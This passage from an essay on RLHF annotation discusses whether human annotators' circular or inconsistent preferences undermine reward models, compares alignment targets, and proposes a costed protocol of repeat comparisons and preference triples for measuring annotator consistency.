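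This argument is less decisive than it looks. She considered each of the three moves an improvement worth paying for. The loss shows that her preferences conflict, but not which of them she should change. She could also protect herself without changing any, by refusing to go back to a flat she has paid to leave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise deny that rationality requires preferences to fit together across every situation. They suggest building AI systems whose preferences are coherent only locally and don't amount to a utility function.

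Annotators lose no money by making circular choices, but those choices create a problem for the developer, whose scores can't represent them. Coherence is therefore better understood as a requirement of the scoring method than as a duty of the person. People may still have reason to become more coherent in particular cases. For example, someone who learns that she approved a treatment when it was described by its survival rate, but rejected it when it was described by its death rate, would probably want to reconsider.

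Some alignment researchers hold that a system can't fully align with inconsistent preferences. If a user's preferences form a cycle, she will prefer another answer to whichever one the system gives. They are right if alignment means always giving people what they like best, but weaker aims remain possible. A system can follow the requests it understands, and avoid working against the user, without a complete ranking of everything she wants. For groups, it could make only changes that everyone affected understands and accepts, though few decisions that affect many people would qualify.

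Others think the target should be idealised values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes ideal preferences as those people would have if they were rational and informed. On this view, inconsistent clicks are early evidence about values people haven't yet worked out. But nobody can observe idealised values, and a cycle of three choices can be broken by reversing any one of them. A developer who picks which one to reverse is deciding what the annotator would want on reflection. It would be safer to show her all three choices and ask which, if any, she would like to change.

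Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. They would have the people affected negotiate standards for a good assistant, then align the assistant with those standards. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference, though both professions share principles such as respecting patients' autonomy.

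This would change what a coherence test measures, but the test would still be useful. Someone would have to judge whether an answer meets the agreed standard, rather than an annotator choosing the answer she likes, and those judgements could also vary from week to week.

### Would testing silence the undecided?

If developers kept only coherent annotators, they would lose people who are torn or have no opinion. Suppose 30% of annotators firmly prefer answer A, 20% firmly prefer B, and the other half have no view and click at random. A wins 55% of the clicks. If the developer removes everyone without a view, A wins 60%, and the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The larger gap makes the question look more settled, although half the original annotators had no opinion on it.

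Whether this is a mistake depends on why the developer asked people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, and the table shows how each applies to coherence tests.

| Role of the annotators | Whom to choose | May a developer exclude inconsistent annotators? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' own judgement to new cases | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes, since the designers can overrule them anyway |
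| Provide evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes, if their inconsistency shows that they are unreliable on these facts |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, as in a poll | No, because the undecided are part of the result |
| Decide on behalf of the public | A random or representative group | No, because their authority depends on being representative |

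The table has four rows because Coyne divides the evidence role in two. The last column is an inference from Coyne's rules for choosing annotators, and the protection it describes wouldn't cover someone who clicks without reading.

Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is the wrong check when they represent a community or decide for it, since they may legitimately disagree. Checking whether each annotator gives the same answer when asked again avoids this problem, because a representative can vote against everyone else and still vote the same way next week. But if her vote depends on which answer appears on the left, it is weak evidence of what she wants.

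A developer could respect undecided annotators by giving them a "no preference" button and publishing how many people used it on each kind of prompt. Someone who is undecided about politics may still have firm views on clarity, so it is better to leave out an uninformative answer than to remove the person who gave it. Klie and colleagues similarly warn that filtering out disputed items can make a dataset less diverse.

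Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing each one for its purpose. A developer might ask doctors whether a medical answer is accurate, and ask a representative sample of the public whether its tone is acceptable. Strict consistency requirements would be reasonable for the doctors but not for the public.

### A protocol for 100,000 comparisons

A minimal test would add two sets of judgments to a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. Annotators would judge a random 1,000 pairs again in a later session, with the answers' positions swapped. For another 500 prompts, one annotator would compare all three pairs among three answers in a single session, with other items between them.

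If repeat agreement is near 75%, 1,000 repeats measure it to within about 2.7 percentage points. If 12% of triples form cycles, 500 triples measure that rate to within about 2.8 points. These margins assume annotators are about equally consistent. If the 1,000 repeats come from 50 annotators repeating 20 pairs each, and their long-run agreement rates typically differ from the average by 10 points, the margin on repeat agreement grows to about 3.8 points.

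The test requires at most 2,500 extra judgements, 1,000 for the repeats and three for each of the 500 triples. If the developer already planned to collect one comparison from each triple, the total falls to 2,000. The comparisons in the triples can also serve as training data. At $5 per comparison, the dataset would cost $500,000, about the size of what Lambert calls a smaller contract. The test would add at most $12,500. The developer would also have to record who made each judgement and when.

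The results of the two parts of the test are easier to interpret together. If annotators have fixed rankings, repeat agreement of 75% implies cycles in 12.5% of triples, or fewer if errors are concentrated on closely matched pairs. Allowing for chance in both measurements, a cycle rate above about 16% would need another explanation.

The developer should decide in advance how to respond to each result. The table gives reasonable responses, though no one has established exact thresholds.

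| Result | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement of 90% or more | An error rate of about 5% or less | Spend the money on new prompts |
| About 75%, with changes mostly on close pairs | Ordinary errors, at a rate of about 15% | Record how strong each preference is, and don't expect a reward model to predict more than about 85% of clicks |
| About 75%, with changes concentrated on certain topics | Unclear questions or missing opinions | Reword the questions, add a "no preference" option and test again |
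| Near 50% for one annotator | Random clicking, indifference or no opinion | Check her other work and talk to her before removing anything |
| More cycles than errors predict | Possibly circular preferences | Have the same people judge those triples twice in one session |
| No more cycles than errors predict | No sign of circular preferences | Keep using scores |

The last result is quite possible. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes an experiment that tested people's preferences between states of health, designed so that random errors were unlikely to produce more cycles in one direction than the other. Few people violated transitivity. The study was narrow, with students judging a handful of health states that many had never experienced. But a similar finding for chatbot answers would give developers a reason not to adopt more complicated methods designed for cycles.

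### What the protocol would miss

A random sample of repeats measures agreement on rare topics imprecisely. If political questions make up 1% of the dataset, about 10 of the 1,000 repeats will be political, and the margin of error on their agreement rate will be about 27 points. This imprecision is a serious problem because Ghafouri and colleagues are most worried about value-laden questions. The developer could reserve 300 repeats for such questions, which would reduce the margin to about 5 points, and then reweight the results to estimate agreement for the whole dataset.

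The protocol also misses consistent mistakes, such as always preferring longer answers, and steady differences in what annotators take "helpful" to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or checking statistically whether some items work differently for different groups. The protocol would miss effects of wording too, unless the developer rewords some of the repeated questions.

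A larger sample doesn't solve this kind of problem. Klie and colleagues describe a dataset called TACRED, whose creators checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later checked every item and put the figure at 23.9%. Chance would account for only about 3 points of the difference, though Klie and colleagues treat it as a lesson about sample size. The two groups probably applied different standards, or the creators' sample wasn't representative.

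The protocol also would not show whether acting on its results produces a better model. A developer could test this by training two reward models on equal budgets. The first would learn from 102,500 ordinary comparisons. For the second, the developer would run the protocol on an early batch, revise the questions based on the results, and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons made with the revised questions. Each reward model would then pick the best of several answers to new prompts, and people who had worked on neither dataset would say which picks they preferred.
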